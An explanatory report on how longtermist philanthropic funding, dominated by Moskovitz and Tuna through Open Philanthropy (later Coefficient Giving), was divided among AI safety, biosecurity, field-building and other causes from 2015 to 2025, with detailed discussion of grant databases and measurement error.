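# How longtermist philanthropy was divided among causes, 2015 to 2025

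## Who gave money to longtermist causes between 2015 and 2025?

Longtermist philanthropy aims to protect or improve humanity's long-run future. It has few donors, and one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money between 2015 and 2025. Donors have mostly paid for work to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and from pandemics, and have given smaller sums to work on nuclear risk, academic research and the training of people who might work on these problems. Many donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good.

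### What counts as longtermist giving

Moskovitz and Tuna's advisers began funding AI safety in 2015, before the philosopher William MacAskill proposed the term "longtermism" in October 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* gives the two versions he later settled on. Longtermism holds that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. A donor can accept the first version and still spend heavily on other causes, as Moskovitz and Tuna did on global health and farm animals. The *Glossary of Terms* from Open Philanthropy, which advises the couple, reduces the idea to three premises: future people matter, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better or worse.

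Longtermist giving is giving that a funder chooses mainly for its expected effect on the long-run future, whatever the funder calls it. Nobody can tell a funder's motive from the grant alone. Someone who cares only about people now alive, but fears an engineered pandemic within the decade, has good reason to fund early detection of new pathogens. AI grants can also be justified for the sake of either people now alive or the long-run future if the technology is close. In 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years at 10% or more, by which he meant AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy quoted this estimate in its review of 2024.

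When Open Philanthropy promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive, it described a division between causes with verifiable impact "within our lifetimes" and causes aimed at the very long-run future. It called the second portfolio "Longtermism", then renamed it "Global Catastrophic Risks" (GCR), reasoning that these disasters could also kill many people soon. Staff in that portfolio often ask how much a grant lowers the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. Global catastrophic risks include existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently wreck its prospects.

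The new label did not substantially change the portfolio. For example, Open Philanthropy noted on the page of the team that funds recruitment and training that the team had simply been renamed from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". It is therefore sensible to count the whole portfolio as longtermist under both names. This includes some grants that a donor with no interest in future generations would also make, but removing them would require guesswork.

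The causes are these:

- AI safety and governance: research on making advanced AI systems behave as intended, and policy work on how companies and states should build and use them.
- Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness: preventing, detecting and containing outbreaks, especially engineered ones.
- Nuclear risk: policy work to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive.
- Field-building: recruiting, training, advising and connecting people who may work on a cause.
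- Global priorities research: academic work, mostly in philosophy and economics, on which problems most deserve resources.
- Forecasting: better methods for putting probabilities on future events.
- Resilience: preparation that would help people survive and recover from a catastrophe, such as a food supply that does not depend on sunlight.
- Suffering risks: work to avoid futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale.
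- Digital minds: research on whether AI systems or other software might have experiences or moral standing.
- Space governance: rules for how states and companies use and settle space.

### How the money travelled

Few of the large donors picked grantees themselves. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, started the foundation Good Ventures with Tuna in 2011. Good Ventures has said it has no full-time staff and relies on two partners, Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes by asking how important each one was, how neglected it was and whether money could help solve it. Programme officers then looked for organisations working on the cause, assessed them and recommended grants, which Good Ventures funded.

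In 2023 Good Ventures gave $575 million to grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, across all causes, and only about $4 million to other areas of interest to the foundation. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes the organisation as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of its history.

The couple still made the final decisions. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that its staff sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. A gap in Good Ventures' giving can therefore reflect the donors' preference as well as the advisers' ranking.

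Some funders gave through regranting, in which a person or fund receives the money and chooses the final recipients. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million in 2023 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants of its own, so the same dollar can appear under both funders.

### The main funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By November 2025 it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but that total includes money for malaria nets, animal welfare and housing policy. Moore (2026), in a survey for the charity Giving What We Can, estimated that about half of the money Open Philanthropy moved in 2025 went to reducing catastrophic risks.

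The FTX Future Fund was the only new funder that looked able to rival it. Its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The fund opened in February 2022 and shut that November, when FTX went bankrupt. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism*, a forum post from the fund's first weeks, added FTX to a chart of effective altruist giving as a new funder alongside Moskovitz. Sempere (2022) cited a Forbes figure of $160 million for everything the wider FTX Foundation had given by September 2022, and guessed that 50% to 80% of the grants were longtermist. If the same share of the dollars was longtermist, longtermist causes received $80 million to $128 million.

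Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has been the steadiest donor after Moskovitz and Tuna. Since 2019 he has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has no endowment and runs rounds in which outside evaluators advise on grants, mostly on AI risk. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, reports that the SFF's annual totals were $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The fund's running total minus the amount for 2026 gives roughly $150 million for 2019 to 2025.

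The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave far less. It started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and raised money from individual donors and larger funders such as Open Philanthropy. Manifund estimates that the fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, typically in grants of $10,000 to $150,000, and finds only $1.2 million in the fund's public records for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026.

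Longview Philanthropy serves many donors rather than one. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to advise wealthy people on their giving strategies and which grants to make. It also runs pooled funds, including one for nuclear weapons policy. Longview directed over $75 million in 2025, and Manifund classifies about $60 million of that as AI safety funding. Open Philanthropy paid some of Longview's early running costs.

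Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that four people founded in 2019. It was first called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and then Polaris Ventures. It makes grants and for-profit investments, and does not seek outside donations. Its AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Manifund puts Macroscopic's AI safety giving in 2025 at $30 million, but this figure is somewhat uncertain because Moore lists Macroscopic among the organisations whose totals the survey could not establish.

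Founders Pledge, active since 2015, asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they earn when they sell their companies, then advises them on where to give it. Moore names it as the only impact-focused charity evaluator that covers pandemics or AI risk. It also serves donors with other interests, so it is unclear how much of its money is longtermist. A commenter on Rubens's *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a public tally of effective altruist grants, doubted that Founders Pledge publishes enough detail to sort its giving by year and cause.

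The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and also funds others, has received a few very large gifts. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it tokens worth about $665 million in 2021. Its own grants have been much smaller than Buterin's gift. Manifund counts eight for 2025, totalling $7.08 million.

Several other funders started late or gave relatively little. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, gave an estimated $15 million in 2025. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to AI safety in 2025. Cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced a plan to give $20 million a year to AI safety, but according to Manifund the plan did not materialise.

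### From 2015 to the renaming of Open Philanthropy

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Open Philanthropy, still a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, starts funding AI safety. Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy becomes independent in June. The LTFF opens. MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism" in October. |
| 2018 | Cargill founds Longview Philanthropy. |
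| 2019 | The SFF and the Center for Emerging Risk Research begin work. |
| 2021 | The Future of Life Institute receives Buterin's cryptocurrency gift. |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens in February and closes in November. |
| 2024 | Good Ventures leaves several areas. Open Philanthropy begins advising other donors in earnest. |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy appeals for more AI safety funders and renames its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI". |
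| 18 November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving. |

The October name change was partly meant to correct the public image of the AI work. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) said that the vast majority of the programme's grants still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk, and that the new name better covered the rest.

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for changing its name in November 2025. Many outsiders treated it and Good Ventures as the same organisation, which made it harder to attract new clients, and people also confused it with better-known bodies. The word "open", which dated from 2014, had referred partly to its unusual transparency. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they found that this did not scale. The leadership debated a change in February 2025, hired a naming agency and accepted its suggestion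 of "Coefficient", the term for a number that multiplies whatever is next to it.

As a result, Coefficient Giving turned its programmes into funds that any large donor could join. Each fund had its own page and featured grants, which replaced a central database. Coefficient Giving kept its method for choosing causes and its main client, whose giving it expected to grow.

### How far one couple dominated

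The best side-by-side figures are Manifund's for AI safety in 2025, which it calls best guesses. Its table lists eight funders, who gave about $566 million in total. Coefficient Giving gave $409 million, or 72%. That includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, without which its share is 67%. Other errors understate its share, because the public database leaves out some AI grants and the table counts some money twice where one funder gave it to another.

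Moore's survey allows a rough check that includes pandemics and other catastrophic risks. About 30% of all the money it covers went to catastrophic risks in 2025. The share was about 50% for Coefficient Giving and about 10% for other organisations. These figures are consistent only if Coefficient Giving moved about half of all the money, and so accounted for 25 of the 30 percentage points, or five-sixths of the catastrophic-risk total. However, Moore rounded heavily and used an AI model to help with the sorting. Changing the 10% figure by five points either way would put Coefficient Giving's share of the catastrophic-risk total anywhere from about 70% to just over 90%. The estimate is also probably too high because totals for funders such as Macroscopic are missing.

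Benjamin Todd, who had just advised on a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024) that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, and that individual grantees often got 80% of their income from it. He guessed that organisations in categories Good Ventures would not fund, or would not fully fund, could reach only about a quarter of the available capital.

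Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 15% of the funds that Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024, and more than twice that dollar amount in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money, over $300 million in two years, went mostly to global health. The couple therefore probably supplied a larger share of Coefficient Giving's longtermist funding than of its total funding. In 2026 Moskovitz also joined Tallinn as a second donor to the SFF's main round and funded $29 million of the $63 million it recommended.

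One foundation supplied two-thirds of the money or more, which affects how to interpret every later figure on how longtermist money was split. A shift towards AI, for example, may reflect a single decision by Moskovitz, Tuna or their advisers, even if no other donor changed their giving. If a dozen funders of equal size had all moved towards AI, that would be some evidence that separate people had weighed the causes and agreed.

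## How can the amount given to each cause be measured?

Every total for longtermist giving comes from adding up the grants that funders disclose, since nobody publishes an official account. Careful people have reached very different results from much the same lists of grants.

### The raw records

Open Philanthropy's grant database was the most important record for most of the decade. It listed each grant's title, recipient, amount and date, with a focus-area tag naming the cause. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has its own list. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the lists contain the vast majority of grants, and staff usually add each grant within a few months of making it. They sometimes combine similar grants in one entry. In rare cases they leave a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient or hamper its work, especially in a sensitive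 political or legal setting. The omitted grants probably include more AI policy work than university research.

The SFF publishes the amounts it recommends, which can differ from what its donors pay. Manifund reports that the SFF lowered the published total for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million within two weeks and publicly withdrew one recommendation.

EA Funds, the group of pooled funds that included the LTFF, used to publish reports explaining its grants. *EA Funds has a public grants database* explains that the fund managers found these reports too time-consuming and turned to a public database. That database is incomplete. EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 LTFF grants worth $35.5 million, but Manifund found that about 123 of them, worth $4.9 million, were missing from the database.

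The FTX Future Fund's website went offline after FTX went bankrupt, so compilers use an archived copy of its grant list. For some other nonprofits, they use Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the US tax authority. A few funders publish no itemised list, so compilers have to guess their totals.

### The compilations

The Donations List Website, an early compilation by Vipul Naik and Issa Rice, has separate pages for donors, recipients and donor–recipient pairs. It lists thousands of donations from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, EA Funds and private individuals, according to *Donations List Website (retroactive)* (2023), Manifund's record of a $2,500 grant to Naik for work he had already done. Naik calls the site preliminary and un-vetted in *Donation history*.

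Tyler Maule's 2022 spreadsheet, *Historical EA funding data*, combined public grants from effective altruist funders. It listed $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Jacco Rubens could find no newer summary, so he published an update under the same title in November 2025. He now directs readers to the *EA Grants Database* (2026), a website that a script updates from funders' lists. Its first readers noticed that the smallest "grants" were parsing errors and that Coefficient Giving's recent grants were missing. Its developer fixed both problems.

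Two compilations cover only AI safety. In *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, Stephen McAleese counted grants from the main funders, and he updated it in January 2025 with figures for 2024. Manifund launched Trace in August 2026 and by November had recorded $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. An AI model assigns most of Trace's cause tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace includes a lump-sum guess for each funder that does not report its grants. For example, itemised grants make up only 9% of the $47 million it attributes to the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

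These sources draw on some of the same data. Maule, McAleese, Rubens and Manifund all used Open Philanthropy's database, and Manifund also imported some of Naik's records, so two compilations may agree because they contain the same mistake.

### From a list of grants to a yearly total

Anyone adding up grants first has to decide which donors and grants to count. Maule's total for 2019 differed from that of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which included every entry in Open Philanthropy's database and added guesses for undocumented donors. Maule added no guesses and left out the roughly 20% of Open Philanthropy's money that went to areas such as criminal justice reform. McAleese's total of $111.2 million for 2024 includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $12.9 million from two programmes that AI companies set up. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of that total, or 72%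 if those three items are excluded.

One of Rubens's readers objected that many funders outside effective altruism support the same charities, and suggested adding up what each charity receives. A compiler who had looked into this replied that the data were much harder to get than he had expected.

The compiler must then map tags to causes. Open Philanthropy used 25 focus areas when Maule made his tally, and he sorted them into broader causes by his own judgement. The database download gives each grant only one tag, even if the grant serves two causes. In May 2024, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $2.38 million to the MATS programme, which trains AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* lists this grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a compiler could count it as field-building based on its tag or as AI safety based on its subject. The tagging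 is also inconsistent. Readers of *Breakdown of Open Philanthropy grants to date* noticed that a grant for chicken welfare reforms had the general farm-animal tag, even though more specific tags existed.

Regranted money appears in both the original funder's total and the regrantor's, so a compiler has to remove it from one of them to avoid counting it twice. For example, if the compiler removes Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million grant to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total, as McAleese did, the money is counted under the causes the LTFF chose. If the compiler removes it from the LTFF's total, the money is counted under whatever cause Open Philanthropy assigned to the grant. The choice can therefore change the amount attributed to each cause, but it doesn't change the grand total.

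The compiler must also choose whether to count grants when they are awarded (commitments) or when they are paid (payments). In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million to cover three years. Counting commitments puts the full amount in 2025, but counting payments would put about $8.5 million in each year if the payments were equal. Commitments are better for studying a funder's decisions, while payments are closer to what grantees could spend in a given year. Most tallies count commitments because Open Philanthropy's database gives the award date and the full amount. A reader warned Maule that this could create false trends, since Open Philanthropy had made several large animal welfare grants in 2021 that lasted two or three years, and a fall in 2022 might not mean that it had lost interest in the cause.

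Inflation is easier to handle. Rubens converted everything to 2025 dollars using US consumer prices, which raises the earlier totals. One of Maule's readers suggested using knowledge workers' wages instead. Either adjustment changes the growth rate but not a cause's share within a year, because it multiplies the amount given to the cause and the year's total by the same number.

Finally, the compiler has to allow for grants that funders have not yet published. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's entries seemed to stop around June, so Maule divided its total by 0.49, the fraction of earlier years' money dated January to June. Rubens doubled GiveWell's first-half total for 2025. Both methods assume that past giving predicts giving in the second half of the year. Older figures can also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's GCR Opportunities Fund fell from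 $97.0 million to $85.0 million. Manifund inferred that staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

### A $13 million grant without its AI tag

Maule's first figures for 2022 show how much the total for a cause can depend on how grants are tagged. His spreadsheet contained $139.5 million of longtermist grants for the year to date, $97 million from FTX and $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy. One reader split Open Philanthropy's part by tag and found $26.2 million for "Longtermism", $14.4 million for biosecurity and only $1.8 million for AI, which was a single award to support 11 researchers over five years. FTX had given about $20 million to AI, so the reader concluded that it had outspent Open Philanthropy on AI by more than ten to one.

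Maule replied that the tags were misleading. "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" was a subcategory of "Longtermism", and the download kept only one tag per grant. One grant from March 2022, worth over $13 million, had both tags on the website but only "Longtermism" in the download.

Moving that grant raises Open Philanthropy's AI total from $1.8 million to at least $14.8 million, or from 4% to 35% of its longtermist grants. FTX's AI total is then less than one and a half times Open Philanthropy's, rather than eleven times. AI's share of the two funders' combined grants rises from 16% to 25%.

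The combined share is at least 25%, because some of the roughly $13 million still listed under "Longtermism" may also have gone to AI. At least $3 million of that went to the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt for short videos instead. If all the rest was for AI, the combined share would be 32%.

### Three totals for 2025

Coefficient Giving's public grant lists for 2025 do not match what it reported. Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list and 43 grants worth $85.0 million on the GCR Opportunities Fund's list. Together, these make up the $409 million in Manifund's table of AI safety funders.

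Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in funding for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is $26.7 million more than the total listed for Coefficient Giving's whole AI fund, even though the description of the $351 million leaves out AI policy, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

One explanation is that some field-building grants are on the GCR Opportunities list. The $351 million could then fit within the $409 million, leaving $58 million for AI policy and work on other risks. Another explanation is that the AI list is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, more than the 189 entries on the entire AI fund's list. If several grants were combined into single entries, that could explain the missing rows without any missing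 money. However, Manifund found that several large AI grants announced in 2026 were absent from the public lists, so some 2025 grants may well be missing too.

Manifund's total of $409 million is too high if the GCR Opportunities Fund paid for work unrelated to AI, and too low if Coefficient Giving left out large AI grants. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell which error is bigger, so the true amount could be more than $409 million.

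### Why the 2024 and 2025 figures cannot be compared

Open Philanthropy's own figures show its AI giving growing much more slowly than a comparison of McAleese's and Manifund's figures suggests. McAleese puts the funder's AI safety grants at $63.6 million in 2024, while Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, more than six times as much.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
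| McAleese's count of AI safety grants | $63.6 million | – |
| Funder's figure for technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million |
| Funder's figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million |
| Manifund's sum of two whole funds | – | $409 million |

The apparent sixfold rise can be split into three steps. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for 2024, which is 2.6 times McAleese's count for that year. Coefficient Giving's figure for 2025 is 2.1 times its 2024 figure, and Manifund's total for 2025 is 1.2 times Coefficient Giving's. Together, the steps make a 6.4-fold rise, but only the second is growth under a constant definition.

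The gap in the 2024 figures probably has two main causes. McAleese set out to count research aimed at reducing risks from advanced AI, while the funder's $168 million includes field-building, such as the MATS grant filed under another tag. He also updated his figures in January 2025, so a lag of a few months would have left out many grants from late 2024. Manifund checked the 2025 lists in October 2026, which gave the funder more than nine months to fill them in.

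The SFF's totals for 2024 also differ. McAleese found $19.86 million for all causes, including $13.2 million for AI safety, while the chart on the SFF's homepage shows $41 million. This is probably because McAleese counted the recommendations from one round and the chart also covers gifts that the SFF organised outside that round. AI safety received two-thirds of the money McAleese counted, but dividing his $13.2 million by the chart's $41 million would wrongly give 32%.

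### Conclusions that Rubens withdrew

Rubens's first version showed effective altruist grantmaking declining steadily since 2022. He also thought AI and other longtermist causes were displacing global health in 2025, although he called that year's data a rough estimate. One reader calculated from his figures that longtermist grants had fallen 13% between 2022 and 2024.

Other readers supplied missing data. One noted that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025, about $155 million more than Rubens had estimated. Another found evidence that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. A third pointed to a survey covering Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and many smaller funders, which showed an increase between 2023 and 2024.

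Rubens added the new figures and wrote that they contradicted his conclusion that total funding was falling. He also marked some of his original observations as no longer endorsed. But the correction made the trend harder to read, because Open Philanthropy's totals now allowed for unpublished grants in 2024 and 2025 but not in earlier years. Rubens warned that the two periods were "really not comparable".

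He had also broken down Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants by cause, and found that funding for AI had risen while funding for everything else had stayed about the same. A reader doubted this because several well-known research groups working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk. The breakdown left out the SFF and EA Funds, so it could not show whether total longtermist funding for causes other than AI had fallen.

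### How much error to allow

A reasonable margin of error for AI's share of longtermist giving in a single year is about ten percentage points either way. The misfiled grant of 2022 moved the share by nine points. In 2025, uncertainty about how much of the GCR Opportunities Fund went to AI has a similar effect. Based on the two public lists plus the $65 million that Coefficient Giving reports for biosecurity, AI's share is 68% if none of the fund's money went to AI and 86% if all of it did, a range of nine points either side of 77%.

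The newest year in any tally needs a wider margin of error, perhaps 15 points, because some of its grants have not been published yet and may be split differently among causes. If AI receives 70% of the money in published grants and 90% of the money in unpublished ones, and half of all the money is in unpublished grants, then AI's true share is 80%, while the tally shows 70%.

Errors in both years' figures affect any measured change in a cause's share of funding. If each share could be wrong by ten points and the errors are unrelated, the difference between them could be wrong by about 14. A five-point rise is therefore weak evidence that funders changed their priorities, while a 30-point rise is hard to explain by measurement error alone. The error is smaller when one compiler has used the same tags and the same funders for both years, because many of the mistakes cancel out.

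Funding for small causes is even harder to measure, because one grant can make up most of a year's total. If a cause usually receives $2 million a year and a funder awards it $6 million to cover three years, a tally by award date shows funding tripling and then falling to zero for two years. Totals over several years better reflect what these causes received.

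## How was the money divided, year by year?

Nobody has published a breakdown by cause that covers every longtermist funder in every year from 2015 to 2025. The table therefore follows Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) and lists other funders' totals alongside. Percentages are shares of the amounts in the same row.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Field-building | Nuclear, research and other | Other funders' totals |
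|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2M (60%) | $0.3M (15%) | None found | $0.5M (25%) | Musk: $10M |
| 2016 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 2017–2019, yearly average for all funders | $40M (33%) | $41M (34%) | $26M (22%) | $13M (11%) | Included |
| 2020 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| 2021 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | Buterin: $665M in tokens |
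| 2022 | At least $72M | $14M by about June | At least $72M | No figure | See next row |
| 2022, FTX Future Fund only, to mid-year | $20M (15%) | $30M (23%) | $34M (26%) | $47M (36%) | – |
| 2023 | $46M | No figure | No figure | No figure | SFF: $33M |
| 2024 | $168M, with field-building (85%) | $30M (15%) | Counted under AI | No figure | SFF: $41M |
| 2025 | $351M, with field-building (84%) | $65M (16%) | Counted under AI | No figure | SFF: $35M; Longview: over $75M |

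The amounts are mostly commitments, without adjustment for inflation. They come from these sources:

- 2015 and 2022: grants in Open Philanthropy's database, added up by focus-area tag. The 2022 sums are minimums because the list is incomplete. The biosecurity figure for 2022 and the FTX row come from the discussion under *Historical EA funding data*.
- 2017–2019: an estimate by 80,000 Hours, which includes a guess for smaller donors.
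- 2023: McAleese's count of AI safety grants.
- 2024 and 2025: totals from Coefficient Giving, whose description of the AI total does not mention AI policy. The shares leave out every cause except AI, field-building and biosecurity, so they are higher than AI's true share of all longtermist giving.

The last column omits the LTFF's few million dollars a year and roughly $40 million that the SFF gave from 2019 to 2022. Some money in that column may also appear elsewhere, because funders give to one another. The database also generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025).

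No source gives a yearly figure for nuclear risk or for global priorities research (the study of which causes to prioritise). The 2017–2019 estimate counts nuclear risk under "other global catastrophic risk", a category that received $11 million and also included extreme climate change. Nuclear work therefore received at most 9% of longtermist money in those years. The same estimate counts global priorities research under field-building.

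### From three grants to a steady programme

Open Philanthropy made three longtermist grants in 2015. In April it gave $300,000 to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, which studied US defences against biological threats. In July it gave $500,000 to a group working on the governance of solar radiation management, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. The largest grant, $1,186,000 in August, went to the Future of Life Institute for AI research and made up all of AI's 60% share that year. Musk's gift to the same institute was eight times as large.

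AI grants grew unevenly after that. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021, in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3 million a year. Its forecasts imply that Open Philanthropy gave AI an average of about $31 million a year, or about $36 million excluding the very small first year.

The trend is less certain than the analysis suggests. Its figure of 90% confidence that the yearly amount grew comes from subtracting the p-value of 0.11 from one. But a p-value is the chance of seeing a slope at least this far from zero if there were no trend, so subtracting it from one does not give the probability that growth was real. The fitted line explains only 42% of the variation between years. With seven data points, a 90% confidence interval for the slope runs from just below zero to about $19 million a year.

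The later figures support this reconstruction. Seven years at $31 million a year come to about $216 million. Adding $72 million for 2022 and $46 million for 2023 gives $334 million, and McAleese counted $336 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants up to 2023. The match is partly luck, since the $216 million is in 2020 dollars and the other figures are not, but it makes a large gap in the 2022 list of AI grants unlikely.

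### The estimate for 2019

AI and biosecurity received almost equal funding in the late 2010s, according to 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Its table for 2019 puts all effective altruist giving at $416 million. Its rows for longtermist causes and field-building add up to $120 million, or 29%. Some of the field-building money supported effective altruism in general, so the strictly longtermist total was lower.

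Most of the table labelled 2019 is an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019, which 80,000 Hours used because many of the grants lasted three years or more. 80,000 Hours guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to longtermist causes and field-building, based on a rough tally of the medium-sized donors its author knew about. It divided that amount among causes based on its impressions.

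That guess makes up a quarter of the $120 million, so the split between AI and biosecurity may not be even. If $10 million of the money counted under biosecurity went to AI, AI's share would be 42% and biosecurity's 26%.

Maule's later tally has a lower total for 2019. For longtermist giving, the main difference is that he included no guess for undocumented donors. Removing the earlier tally's $30 million guess would lower its longtermist total to about $90 million. Maule also used single calendar years, so his figure counts a large 2019 grant in full, while a three-year average counts only a third of it.

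Rubens counted some of Open Philanthropy's scientific research funding as longtermist because it supported biosecurity, whereas 80,000 Hours listed all $22 million of scientific research separately. Rubens's rule would therefore raise biosecurity's share in the late 2010s, possibly well above AI's.

### The FTX year and the contraction

The FTX Future Fund awarded about $131 million by the middle of 2022. This slightly exceeds the top of the range implied by Sempere's guess for the whole FTX Foundation, perhaps because the fund had not yet paid some of its awards. AI received 15% of the money awarded, less than biosecurity or field-building. The fund awarded about $34 million to effective altruist organisations, more than all the other funders in *Historical EA funding data* had given to such work in the previous two years combined.

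Open Philanthropy still gave more to AI than FTX did in 2022, although Maule's first figures had suggested otherwise because AI tags were missing. A later list of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants contains 47 AI grants worth $72 million. McAleese estimated that FTX gave AI safety $32 million between February and August, less than half as much.

Field-building received about as much money as AI in 2022. Open Philanthropy gave it at least $72 million, including $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square and $7.8 million for regranting through EA Funds. Adding the FTX money in the table brings field-building to at least $106 million and AI to at least $92 million. McAleese's higher estimate for FTX would make the two totals almost equal.

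In 2023 FTX's money was gone, and Open Philanthropy's AI grants fell by more than a third, from $72 million to $46 million. Two grants from spring 2022 account for all of the fall: $14.5 million for a set of alignment projects on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, and $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends. Without them, the 2022 total would have been $44.5 million, slightly below the 2023 total.

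### The rise in 2024 and 2025

AI safety giving began to recover in 2024. McAleese's count, the only one that covers both years, rises from $46 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2024, and the 2024 figure probably misses some late grants. Berger put the year's commitments to technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million and judged that pace too slow.

The large increase came in 2025, when Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety, security and field-building rose by $183 million. Technical AI safety made up $111 million of the increase, and security and field-building made up the other $72 million. Technical AI safety's share of the total rose from 27% to 45%.

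Technical AI safety alone received $157 million in 2025, more than forecasts had predicted for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year. In 2022, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* extended its trend line and predicted $105 million for 2025, while forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected $70.4 million. The trend line predicted $170 million for 2030.

Biosecurity funding grew just as fast in percentage terms, from $30 million to $65 million, so AI's share in the table hardly moved between 2024 and 2025 even though its funding doubled. The big change came earlier, when the combined share of AI and field-building rose from 62% of the money for AI, field-building and biosecurity in 2017–2019 to 85% in 2024. That rise of 23 percentage points is larger than the likely measurement error, although the 2017–2019 figure covers all funders and the 2024 figure covers only Open Philanthropy.

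### What one long grant does to a single year

In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Counting grants by award date puts the full amount in 2021, while spreading them evenly over their terms puts about $2.2 million of it in each of five years.

The effect on AI's share depends on how much else was given that year. Suppose the other grants matched the 2017–2019 average, with $40 million for AI out of $120 million. Counting the whole grant at once gives AI $51 million out of $131 million, or 39%. Counting only one year's portion gives $42.2 million out of $122.2 million, or 35%. The shares differ by more than four points, although the researchers could spend the same amount either way. Counting the whole grant at once also slightly understates AI's share in the next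 four years.

Three or four such grants in one year could move the share by more than ten percentage points. The problem will be greater in later tallies, because most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million came in 2026.

### Did AI take money from other longtermist causes?

In Rubens's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, funding for AI rose while funding for other areas stayed about the same. He inferred that the extra AI money was either new or came from causes outside longtermism. The breakdown didn't include other funders, such as the FTX Future Fund, SFF and EA Funds.

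By mid-2022, FTX had awarded $77 million to longtermist causes other than AI and field-building, and $20 million to AI. Those causes therefore had more to lose than AI did when FTX collapsed, which may help explain why several research groups outside AI shrank even though Open Philanthropy's funding for their areas seemed steady. These groups could have lost money, or the prospect of it, without any funder moving it to AI.

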